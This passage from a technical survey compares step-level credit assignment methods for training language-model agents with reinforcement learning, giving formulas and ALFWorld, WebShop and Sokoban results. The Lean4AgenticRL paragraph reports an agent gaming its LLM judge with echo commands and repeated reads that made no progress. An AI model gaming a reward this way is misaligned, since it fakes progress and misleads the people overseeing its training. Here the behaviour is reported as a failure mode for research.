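Here $p_{\theta}^{(i)}$ is the pass rate after step $i$ when the current model continues, $p_{\mu}^{(i)}$ is the pass rate when another model continues, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term alone is a common way of labelling steps, but it measures how promising the position is rather than what the step added, so a pointless step in a nearly solved problem gets a high score. The second term measures progress by how much the step changes the other model's pass rate.

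Lee and colleagues labelled mathematics solutions in both ways, using an 8-billion-parameter model for the first term and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the second. Adding the second term took 2.38 times as many generated tokens. A model trained to score steps using the labels with both terms got 49.6 on a step-scoring benchmark, compared with 38.8 for one trained on the first term alone. The experiment changed both the model that continued the solutions and the quantity measured, so it doesn't show how much either change contributed.

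## Crediting steps from outcomes already collected

A trainer who cannot restart the environment, or lacks the compute for the extra attempts, can still get step-level credit from the rollouts that GRPO already collects. The trainer can find states that several rollouts reached and compare what the agent did next, or train a critic and credit each step with the change in the critic's prediction of the final reward.

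### GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same state

Most work on matching states builds on GiGPO, the method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Many states recur without extra sampling because all eight rollouts in a group start from the same initial state and agents keep returning to the same rooms and pages.

GiGPO gathers every visit to a given state, including repeated visits within one rollout, and computes the discounted return of each visit:

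$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

If the only reward comes at the end, this is the final reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every later turn. The experiments used $\gamma=0.95$. GiGPO then normalises each return against the other visits to the same state, and adds the result to the trajectory's ordinary GRPO advantage $A^E$:

$$A^S_t=\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(R\text{ at this state})}{\operatorname{std}(R\text{ at this state})},\qquad A_t=A^E+\omega A^S_t$$

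The weight $\omega$ was 1 throughout.

For example, three WebShop rollouts might reach the same page of search results. Rollout A clicks the wrong shoe, goes back, clicks the right shoe, picks a colour and buys it. Rollout B clicks the right shoe straight away, picks a colour and buys it. Rollout C moves on to the next page of results and never finds the shoe. A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, so their GRPO advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and -1.41. Together, the rollouts visit the first results page four times, including two visits by A.

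| Click on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong shoe | 0.81 | +0.42 | +1.13 |
| A, right shoe | 0.90 | +0.65 | +1.36 |
| B, right shoe | 0.90 | +0.65 | +1.36 |
| C, next page | 0 | -1.72 | -3.14 |

GRPO would have given both of A's clicks +0.71. GiGPO gives the click on the right shoe more credit than the click on the wrong one, but the wrong click still gets positive credit. The difference comes only from the discount, so with $\gamma=1$ the two clicks would get equal credit.

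Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in return. If a state has only two visits and their returns differ, the visits get +1 and -1 regardless of the size of the difference, so saving one turn can count as much as turning a failure into a success. The version of GiGPO without the division avoids this.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7%, and on WebShop from 56.8% to 65.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 13.2 and 6.7 percentage points over GRPO. These are averages over three seeds after 150 updates. The extra arithmetic took about half a second in an update of six minutes. (The paper puts this at under 0.002% of the time, but its own timings give about 0.15%.)

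Feng and colleagues found that removing either half of the combined advantage hurt performance on every task. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, got mixed results when they removed the trajectory half from GiGPO. The success rate barely changed on ALFWorld (90.9% to 91.4%) or WebShop (73.8% to 73.2%). On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the success rate fell from 76.9% to 62.5%, so keeping both halves seems safer.

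### What a matched state leaves out

A step from a state that appears only once can't be compared with any other step, so it gets only the trajectory's advantage. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. In the ALFWorld run, states seen once made up fewer than 35% of the groups and a smaller share of the steps, because most steps were in large groups.

Larger groups can be uninformative too. If all eight rollouts fail, every return is zero, and neither GiGPO nor GRPO provides a learning signal. If all eight succeed, GRPO still provides none, but GiGPO's returns differ because some rollouts took longer, so it can train the agent to finish sooner.

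Matching on the current observation also groups different situations that look alike. In the mug task, two agents may both read that they have arrived at the sink and see an egg and a plate, while only one is carrying the mug. That agent will probably have the higher return whatever it does next. GiGPO then credits its next action with an advantage that came from picking up the mug earlier.

GiGPO's comparison of rollouts, like RTMC's, is observational, so anything the matched state leaves out can bias it. Each visit also has only one continuation. If a fourth shopper clicked the right shoe but then bought it in the wrong size, that click would have a return of 0, and GiGPO would rank it below A's click on the wrong shoe. Loops also distort the baseline. A failed rollout that returns to the results page ten times contributes ten zeros to the mean, which makes the other shoppers' clicks look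 better than they were.

### HGPO: matching the history as well

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, address the agents who look alike but arrived by different routes. To keep prompts short, these agents see only the current observation and the last $K$ turns, so two visits to the same page can involve different prompts. Requiring the recent history to match makes the comparison fairer, but it quickly runs out of data. These are the shares of steps that still had a match with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

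| Earlier states that must also match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |

HGPO therefore uses all the levels at once. It computes an advantage within the group that shares the current state, another within the subgroup that also shares the previous state, and so on up to $K$ earlier states. It then averages these advantages, weighting the one from a group that matches $k$ earlier states in proportion to $(k+1)^\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ and $K=2$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. HGPO leaves out any level where the advantage is zero, so a step with no close match relies on the levels that match fewer earlier states. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* adopts the same scheme.

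The gains over GiGPO were larger for the smaller model. With $K=4$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 93.3% to 94.9% on ALFWorld and from 73.2% to 78.1% on WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 95.6% to 96.0% on ALFWorld and from 77.8% to 79.3% on WebShop, but fell from 95.2% to 94.9% on ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training. He and colleagues suggest that a small model wanders more, so its histories differ more.

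The ablation results are mixed. With $K=2$, removing the history-matched groups cut the smaller model's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 90.2% to 85.1%, but raised its WebShop success from 71.5% to 73.2%. Equal weights did better than the default at $K=2$ and worse at $K=4$. Training only on steps with fully matched histories failed. On WebShop, the simpler change of giving the agent four turns of memory instead of two raised plain GiGPO's success from 66.5% to 73.2%, a larger gain than HGPO added at either memory length.

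Matching the history would separate the two agents at the sink only if the one with the mug picked it up recently enough. If it did so five turns ago, it still looks the same as an agent that never found the mug.

### GraphGPO: distance to the goal

GiGPO scores each visit by the outcome of its rollout. Cheng and colleagues wanted to credit good steps in failed rollouts too. Early in ALFWorld training, they counted about 22% of the steps in failed rollouts as making progress on the task, and about 65% of the steps in successful rollouts as making none.

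Their method, GraphGPO, merges a group's rollouts into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each action is an arrow to the state that followed. The method then finds the shortest route from every state to success, even if the route combines pieces of several rollouts. An action $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$ gets the reward

$$R^G(s,a,s')=r_{\text{succ}}\;\eta^{\,d(s')+c(s,a)}$$

where $d(s')$ is the remaining distance, $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the action (1 in the experiments), $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success and $\eta$ is a discount below 1. If no observed route leads from $s'$ to success, GraphGPO sets its distance to the largest finite distance in the graph plus one. It normalises these rewards among the actions taken from the same state and adds the trajectory advantage, as GiGPO does.

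In the shoe example, the right shoe's page is two actions from success and the wrong shoe's page is four, because the agent has to go back first. The next page of results has no observed route to success, so its distance is set to five. With $\eta=0.95$, the step advantages are +0.97 for the right shoe, -0.60 for the wrong shoe (compared with +0.42 under GiGPO) and -1.33 for the next page. The fourth shopper, who chose the right shoe but the wrong size, would get the same step credit as B for clicking the shoe, because both reached the same page.

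But the shortest route is an optimistic measure. If the agent reaches a page eight times and succeeds from there once, GraphGPO rates the page as highly as one of equal distance from which the agent always succeeds. That is reasonable in a deterministic environment, which both of the paper's formal results assume, because the agent can learn to repeat the successful route. If the success depended on luck in the environment, GraphGPO trains the agent to pursue a success it cannot reliably repeat. *MileGPO* (2026) points out that the reward also cannot distinguish between two destinations at the same distance, and adds credit for intermediate milestones.

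GraphGPO scored 92.7% on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 90.9% for GiGPO and 77.9% for GRPO. On WebShop the three scores were 78.7%, 73.8% and 71.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GraphGPO led GiGPO by one point on ALFWorld and two on WebShop. Its largest gain over GiGPO was on Sokoban, a deterministic game, where a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model reached 87.0% with GraphGPO and 76.9% with GiGPO.

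Cheng and colleagues also tried DAPO's resampling of uniform groups, with up to ten attempts. This raised GiGPO's score on ALFWorld from 90.9% to 96.4%, a larger gain than switching from GiGPO to GraphGPO, but it requires more rollouts.

### SALT: averaging the steps that rollouts share

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also merges rollouts into a graph but uses it more cautiously. It merges two steps only if they start in the same state, take the same action and lead to the same next state. A state here is the last three actions and observations. Merged steps all receive the average of their GRPO advantages, and every other step keeps the advantage of its own rollout.

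In the earlier example, the five pushes on opening the microwave added up to +1.73. If SALT merged those five steps, each would get the average, +0.35, and the sum would stay the same. If the five prompts and outputs were identical, averaging would not change the total update, apart from the effects of clipping and length weighting. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from steps that SALT merges even though their text differs, for instance because the agent reasoned differently before giving the same command.

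On ALFWorld, SALT raised GRPO's result from 81.8% to 85.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 77.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model. These are averages over three training runs, which is better evidence than most papers in this area offer. Li, Wang and colleagues also added SALT to RLOO, a relative of GRPO whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the result on ALFWorld from 79.3% to 87.3% but lowered it on WebShop from 76.8% to 75.2%.

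SALT was also used to train a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps. Text in AppWorld rarely repeats exactly, so SALT converted it to vectors with an embedding model and treated states as equal if their similarity exceeded 0.8. Adding SALT to GRPO raised the success rate from 61.5% to 66.2% on the normal test, but only from 36.3% to 36.8% on the harder one.

The ablations show that SALT's performance depends on good matches. With only the last action and observation in the state, SALT did worse than plain GRPO because it merged steps that did not belong together. Including the last two or three action-observation pairs worked best. With five pairs, matches became so rare that performance fell to about GRPO's level. Groups of four rollouts were too small for SALT to help.

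### ProxMO: similar states in place of identical ones

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, drop the requirement that states match. Their method, ProxMO, compares a step's discounted return with a weighted average over the group, in which similar states count for more. It measures similarity by TF-IDF, a count of shared words that gives rare words more weight, and sets the weight of rollout $j$ in the baseline for rollout $i$ to

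$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\text{sim}_{ij}/0.1)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}_{ik}/0.1)}$$

Judging from the formula, this seems to mostly hide the problem of states seen only once, which Fang and colleagues say it removes. The sum includes rollout $i$, whose similarity to itself is 1. If the other seven states each have a similarity of 0.5, rollout $i$ gets about 95% of the weight in its own baseline, and the step advantage shrinks to under 5% of the difference between its return and their average return. As written, the formula also compares only states at the same turn number, so it misses an agent that reached the same page two turns later. Shared words are also a rough guide to meaning, since "the microwave is open" and "the microwave is closed" share most of their words.

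ProxMO also increases the advantage of a success on a hard task and reduces the penalty for a failure on an easy one. With the published settings, this adjustment changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. In the ablation, success is lower in every ALFWorld category without the adjustment, but the adjustment is so small that the difference looks more like variation between runs.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reported scores rise from GiGPO's 85.2% to 90.6% on ALFWorld and from 62.3% to 67.1% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they rise from 89.5% to 94.5% on ALFWorld and from 74.8% to 76.5% on WebShop. The scores are averages over three seeds, reported without a measure of spread.

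### Comparing the reported gains

Each row below gives the baseline and the new method as the same paper reports them, in per cent.

| Comparison | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO to GiGPO | 72.8 → 86.7 | 77.6 → 90.8 | 56.8 → 65.0 | 66.1 → 72.8 |
| GRPO to GRPO with SALT | 81.8 → 85.2 | 72.5 → 77.8 | 72.2 → 74.7 | 72.4 → 76.2 |
| GiGPO to HGPO ($K=4$) | 93.3 → 94.9 | 95.6 → 96.0 | 73.2 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 79.3 |
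| GiGPO to GraphGPO | 90.9 → 92.7 | 94.3 → 95.3 | 73.8 → 78.7 | 78.4 → 80.3 |
| GiGPO to ProxMO | 85.2 → 90.6 | 89.5 → 94.5 | 62.3 → 67.1 | 74.8 → 76.5 |

These rows can't be used to rank the methods. GiGPO's score on ALFWorld with the smaller model ranges from 85.2% to 93.3%, a wider range than any of its successors' gains over it. Most of the seeds in the HGPO and GraphGPO papers are also test-time seeds, so the reported spreads are little help in predicting how a second training run would turn out. Moving from GRPO to some form of step comparison looks worthwhile, but the evidence for choosing among the refinements is much weaker.

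### Temporal differences: credit from a change in prediction

A critic can estimate the value of a state that no other rollout visited, because it generalises from similar states. It takes the history as input and outputs $V(s)$, a prediction of the discounted reward still to come. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the discounted reward the rollout then received.

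The credit for a single step is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This is any reward on the turn, plus the prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. If the critic is accurate, $\delta_t$ equals the true advantage on average. If it is not, the mistake goes straight into the credit. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) reduces the reliance on any one prediction by adding the errors of later turns, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ each turn:

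$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Consider a shopper who opens the right shoe's page, picks the right colour and then buys without choosing a size, for a reward of 0. Before the three turns, the critic's predictions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\gamma=1$, the advantages are:

| Turn | $\delta_t$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.9$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the right page | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.10 | -0.27 | -0.40 |
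| 2. Pick the colour | +0.2 | +0.20 | -0.20 | -0.52 | -0.60 |
| 3. Buy without a size | -0.8 | -0.80 | -0.80 | -0.80 | -0.80 |

At $\lambda=0$, the two good steps get positive credit even though the purchase failed. At $\lambda=1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the turn, so the good steps also get negative credit for the failure. Training then relies on other rollouts to offset this, much as in GRPO.

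Suppose the critic undervalues the product page, predicting 0.3 instead of 0.6. At $\lambda=0$, opening the right page gets -0.1 and picking the colour gets +0.5. The policy would learn to avoid a good page, and more rollouts would not help until the critic's prediction improved. At $\lambda=1$, the credit for opening the page does not depend on that prediction. A higher $\lambda$ therefore reduces the effect of critic bias but adds noise.

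### Temporal differences without a critic

A trainer can also compute the values from a merged graph, as *Back to the Definition* does with its method GRAFT. Each final state gets the reward of its rollout. Every other state gets the average discounted value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the agent moved to each one. The credit for a step is again the change in value. A page from which one attempt in eight succeeds gets a low value, whereas GraphGPO would score it only by the shortest route. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives each state in its graph an average value.

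Steps from states seen only once are still hard to credit. If a state has only one recorded successor, its value is set to the discounted value of that successor, so the one-step credit is zero. GRAFT adds a form of GAE that averages the later errors reachable in the graph, so these steps get some credit based on what happens later.

GRAFT reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 82.3% on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the paper copies its baselines from earlier work. In an ablation, GRAFT scored only 71.3% on ALFWorld when it used the change in value directly, compared with 96.1% when it normalised that change among the actions at each state. The unnormalised change matches the textbook definition of an advantage, but such an estimate can still train an agent poorly if its scale is wrong.

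### From ArCHer to Turn-PPO

According to Zhang, ArCHer pioneered this approach for language model agents in early 2024. Its critic works turn by turn, while its policy-gradient update works token by token within each turn. AgentPRM (Xi et al., 2025) uses temporal differences and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) to produce training targets for a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. This avoids the many restarts that such labels would otherwise need.

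PPO is commonly applied to agents by treating every token as a separate action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that this makes the critic's job harder, because most transitions add one token while the transition between turns adds a whole web page. Turn-PPO instead treats each complete response as one action. The critic predicts value at the last token of the observation, just before the agent responds, and every token in the response receives the same advantage.

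Treating each turn, rather than each token, as a step also makes discounting usable. A discount factor of 0.99 per turn leaves 90% of the final reward's weight after ten turns, but the same factor per token leaves only 0.004% after a thousand tokens, so early tokens receive almost no credit. Token-level PPO therefore had to keep both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1, while Turn-PPO worked well with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$.

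The results below are average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

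The gains are large on Sokoban and small on WebShop, and Turn-PPO does not report the spread across runs. Turn-PPO also clips the probability ratio of a whole response at once, which blocks far more updates than clipping token by token. The comparison changes both the critic and the clipping, so it does not show which of them helped.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to keep GRPO from crashing on the WebShop task with reasoning by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty and using more varied tasks in each batch. None of these changes prevented the crash. GRPO does not always fail on such tasks, since Cheng and colleagues used it to train a model to 67.1% success on Sokoban.

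### What a critic costs

A critic is usually another language model, often as large as the agent. Training it with mixed precision and the Adam optimiser, a common set-up, takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic therefore adds about 24 gigabytes, and a 7-billion-parameter critic adds about 112 gigabytes. Processing long histories takes further memory. A smaller critic would use less memory but may predict less well.

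In return, PPO does not need several rollouts of the same task. In the WebShop experiments of Li, Zhou and colleagues, each batch of 256 rollouts covered 256 different tasks with PPO and only 16 with GRPO. They found that this variety helped the critic generalise.

Critics are also hard to tune. In the same paper, the critic needed a learning rate five to ten times the agent's, and small changes to either rate could ruin a run. This sensitivity may explain why published PPO scores vary so much, and it makes a weak PPO baseline poor evidence against critics. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, PPO scored 54.4% in the GiGPO paper and 83.5% in the SALT paper. The SALT paper concludes that SALT beats PPO, but with 7 billion parameters its own PPO run reached 85.5% on ALFWorld, above the 77.8% of GRPO with SALT.

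A critic can also have a good average score and still rank actions badly, as the VinePPO experiments showed in mathematics. Zhang treats a critic's output as a proxy for credit until someone has checked it against real continuations. Where restarts are possible, a trainer can run a few dozen continuations from a sample of states to check whether the critic at least gets the direction of change right.

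### Choosing between them

Before training, a trainer can sample a few dozen groups with the starting model and count how many steps share a state with another step that took a different action and had a different return. Counting all repeated states would overstate how many steps can be usefully compared, because rollouts that take the same action in a state provide no information about the alternatives. Late in GiGPO's ALFWorld run, for example, most state groups had six to eight members because the rollouts had become alike.

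If the count is high, GiGPO is a sensible start because it adds almost no computation. Matching recent history as well is worth trying when the observation leaves out something important, such as what the agent is carrying. GraphGPO suits environments where the same action always has the same result. On a live website or with a changing search index, averaging over outcomes is safer than relying on the shortest route.

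If the count is low, as it often is for agents that write code or free text, looser matching can raise it, but false matches can be worse than none, as when SALT performed worse than GRPO. For search agents, a trainer can also group steps by the evidence the agents have retrieved. Otherwise a critic is the natural choice if it fits in memory, especially when rollouts are so slow that eight attempts at each task would be wasteful. If it does not fit, a trainer who can save the environment's state may do better to restart from a few chosen points.

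## Scoring steps with a judge, a reward model or a rule

When all eight attempts at a task fail, comparing their outcomes can't show which steps were useful, however carefully the trainer matches the states. Scoring the steps directly avoids this problem. A program can score a step if its result is checkable. Otherwise, a language model or a trained reward model estimates whether the step helped. Of the 42 credit assignment papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 address the problem that nobody can directly check whether an intermediate step was right.

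### Rewards that a program can check

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to answer trivia questions with at most one Wikipedia search, so an attempt has two turns. A program gives the search 0.2 if it runs without an error and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The final answer earns up to 1.5 for correctness, and formatting earns small rewards.

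Earlier work often added such turn rewards to the outcome reward and credited the whole trajectory with the total. This can reinforce a mistake. Suppose every attempt in a group answers wrongly, but one of them found the right article. Its total is the highest, so GRPO makes its search more likely and its wrong answer more likely too. Zeng and colleagues instead normalise the two rewards separately within the group, giving a turn advantage $\hat A^T$ and an outcome advantage $\hat A^O$, and assign them as

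$$\hat A_{\text{search}}=\hat A^T+\lambda\hat A^O,\qquad \hat A_{\text{answer}}=\hat A^O$$

The search gets both terms because it also affects the final answer, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the outcome.

On the validation questions, this model gave an exactly matching answer 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% when the rewards were merged. Both models always called the search tool correctly and retrieved an accepted answer at similar rates, 79% and 74%. Most of the improvement therefore came after the search, which fits the idea that merged rewards had been reinforcing bad answers. A model trained on outcome rewards alone stopped searching and scored 0, below the untrained model's 4.7%. That run seems to have collapsed, since Search-R1 trained successfully on outcome rewards, so it is probably not a fair measure of them. The training curves cover ten runs, but the validation scores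 have no reported spread.

Software tasks rarely have a check this simple. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), Wang, Friedland and colleagues have the agent write a plan before it starts. A language model then translates the plan into stages in the proof-checking language Lean, each with a condition that should hold when the stage ends. With $\alpha=\pm1$ for the outcome of the task and $\beta=\pm1$ for the stage, a step's reward is

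$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha+0.5\,\beta & \text{if the attempt succeeds}\\ \alpha+0.2\,\beta & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

The possible values are 1.5, 0.5, -0.8 and -1.2, so completing stages can't make a failed attempt look better than a successful one. Another rule lowers the reward to -1 or less for any step that repeats a command or does nothing. The stage and command rewards apply only in groups where either none of the attempts succeed or at least 75% do. The method compares each step with steps from the same stage of other attempts.

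Some of the conditions cannot be proved even though they are written in Lean. Code checks the ones it can decide, and a language model judges the rest. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated and empty commands, the agent learned to satisfy the judge with echo commands and repeated reads that did not advance the task. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. After 30 updates, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified without the penalty, compared with 56.0% with it.

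### Judges that label or grade actions

*TRIAGE* (2026) uses a language model to sort each action into one of four roles, and each role has a fixed score $c$:

| Role | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Taking the mug | 1 |
| Useful exploration | Opening the microwave for the first time | 0.5 |
| No progress, but harmless | An empty walk across the kitchen | -0.1 |
| Regression | Buying the wrong item, or repeating an inspection | -0.5 |

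The action's advantage is the GRPO advantage plus $\lambda c$, with $\lambda=0.2$ on ALFWorld and WebShop. The trainer then standardises these sums across the batch. The judge's input includes up to five turns on either side of the action but not the final outcome.

The correction is small. In the group with two successes out of eight, a regression in a successful attempt still gets $1.73-0.10=+1.63$ before standardisation, and a useful search in a failed attempt gets $-0.58+0.10=-0.48$, so neither changes sign. The role score probably matters most in groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because the GRPO advantage is then zero. It can also add up over many updates, since the outcome terms of an irrelevant step tend to cancel and the role scores do not.

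The judge for these results is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which either writes out its reasoning before answering or answers directly. The figures are percentage success rates, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, 7B agent | WebShop, 7B agent | ALFWorld, 1.7B agent | WebShop, 1.7B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 70.1 | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| TRIAGE, judge without reasoning | 76.8 | 65.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |
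| TRIAGE, judge with reasoning | 87.5 | 77.2 | 56.4 | 55.9 |

A poor judge was worse than no judge in all four comparisons. An audit of 135 hand-labelled actions suggests that this is because poor judges have trouble identifying regressions in attempts that later succeed. On these cases, the judge scored 86.1 with reasoning and 29.2 without it, on a 0–100 scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A 32-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored only 35.9, so reasoning mattered more than size.

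TRIAGE also did better than asking the same judge for a single progress score between -1 and 1, which gave 84.8% on ALFWorld and 72.1% on WebShop with the 7B agent. Setting the regression score to zero lowered TRIAGE's results by about six points on ALFWorld and four on WebShop, while removing the exploration bonus lowered them by less than two points on each.

A judge can also score actions that the agent never carries out. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate websites from screenshots, where every real click is slow. The current agent first attempts a set of tasks, and the trainer saves the screens and histories the agent encounters. The agent then proposes several actions for each saved state. A vision-language model judges whether each action would advance the task, using the screenshot with the proposed click marked on it. GRPO then compares the proposals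 with one another.

This gives an exact comparison at a single state, which GiGPO can make only when rollouts happen to reach the same state. But the judge has to predict what a click would do, and if a button looks right but leads to an error page, the judge may never detect the error.

PRO-CUA raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on WebVoyager tasks from 27.5% to 42.4%. An alternative that rewards only actions matching those in successful attempts reached 34.7%. When both methods used the same states from successful attempts, the judge's advantage was only about two points, so most of the gain seems to come from also using failed attempts. PRO-CUA was also ahead on a second set of web tasks but slightly behind on a third (28.8% against 29.9%). Agents trained with a strict judge, GPT-5-mini, did about as well as those trained with a more lenient 4-billion-parameter judge, because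 GRPO subtracts the average score at each state.

### Reward models trained on whole trajectories

A trainer can also learn step scores from pairs of good and bad trajectories. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that writes a Python function for a simulated user. The request leaves out details, such as how to handle edge cases, and the agent has up to ten rounds to ask about them. Ten hidden unit tests then determine whether it succeeded.

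Their critic sees the reference solution, which the agent does not. Such privileged information makes a good question easy to recognise, because the critic knows which details are missing. The critic $A$ scores each turn, and training fits the totals to a preference between two trajectories, $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$:

$$P(\tau^+\text{ is better})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t A(h_t^+,a_t^+,c)-\sum_t A(h_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big)$$

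Here $c$ is the reference solution and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in totals into a probability. The critic is a language model, and its score for a turn comes from the average log-probability it assigns to the agent's words. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on saved conversations and reported a six-point gain in success over other multi-turn methods.

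But a critic with privileged information can reward luck. If an agent correctly guesses an unstated edge case, its code matches the reference, so the critic may score the guess as highly as a clarifying question. The same problem arises when checking the microwave earns extra credit because the mug happened to be inside.

iStar, the method of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), needs no reference solution. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to prefer the successful trajectories among the agent's own attempts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The score of an action is then the log of a probability ratio,

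$$r_\phi(a_t)=\beta_{\text{DPO}}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the agent and $\beta_{\text{DPO}}$ sets the scale. If the agent clicks a product with probability 0.2 and the reward model would click it with probability 0.3, the log ratio is +0.41. If the reward model's probability is 0.1, it is -0.69. iStar normalises these step scores and adds them to the outcome advantage. The reward model and the agent train in turn, so the scores follow the agent as it changes.

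In both methods, a pair of trajectories determines only the difference between their total scores. The model could assign all of that difference to one click or spread it over ten and fit the pair equally well. It learns a sensible division only if other pairs contain some of the same steps in different combinations. The evidence for these step scores is therefore less direct than their precision may lead readers to assume.

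### DM-PRM: one question about each step

In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask an existing model a yes-or-no question about every step. The model, Jev 1.13, is a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability instead of text. It receives the task, the first observation and a log of the actions and their results. The question is essentially whether the step made progress, given the task and everything earlier in the log. Fan and colleagues call the method DM-PRM (decision-model process reward model).

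The answer $p_k$ becomes a credit by comparison with the other steps in the group:

$$c_k=\frac{p_k-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)},\qquad A_k=A_k^{\text{RL}}+w\,c_k$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group's eight rollouts. $A_k^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from whichever method the trainer already uses, and $w$ is a weight. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences between scores from becoming large credits.

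Steps receive this credit even when every rollout in a group fails, which is common early in training. In the first iteration, 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups had no successful rollouts. Across all the ALFWorld rollouts in that iteration, opening something scored 0.40 on average, a step with no effect scored 0.06, and the overall mean was 0.15. If a failed group had these averages and a standard deviation of 0.2, opening the microwave would get a credit of +1.25 and a command that did nothing would get -0.45.

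Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 150 updates. These are success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over training runs. Each row covers three runs per task, except for GRPO on WebShop (two runs) and GraphGPO on ALFWorld (one run).

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 ± 3.6 | 63.7 ± 8.6 | 59.1 ± 1.0 |
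| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 ± 3.4 | 92.9 ± 1.4 | 72.2 ± 0.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 ± 3.1 | 86.6 ± 1.1 | 66.1 ± 7.6 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 4.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 ± 3.3 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 4.0 | 75.9 ± 2.2 |

DM-PRM's gain over GRPO is large on both tasks, but its WebShop gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the spread between runs. Fan and colleagues themselves point out that most WebShop evaluation goals also occur in training, a flaw in the widely used code. On goals not used in training, GRPO reached 69.2% and DM-PRM 77.0%, with one run each.

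The agent also learned faster with DM-PRM. On ALFWorld, GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% validation success after 70 updates. GiGPO took 120 updates, and GRPO alone never reached 80%. Scoring took under 2% of training time and cost less than 20 dollars per run. However, GiGPO solved more of the ALFWorld tasks within ten steps (62.9% against 53.4% in familiar rooms). GiGPO's discount favours quick solutions, while DM-PRM rewards the agent for visiting new places.

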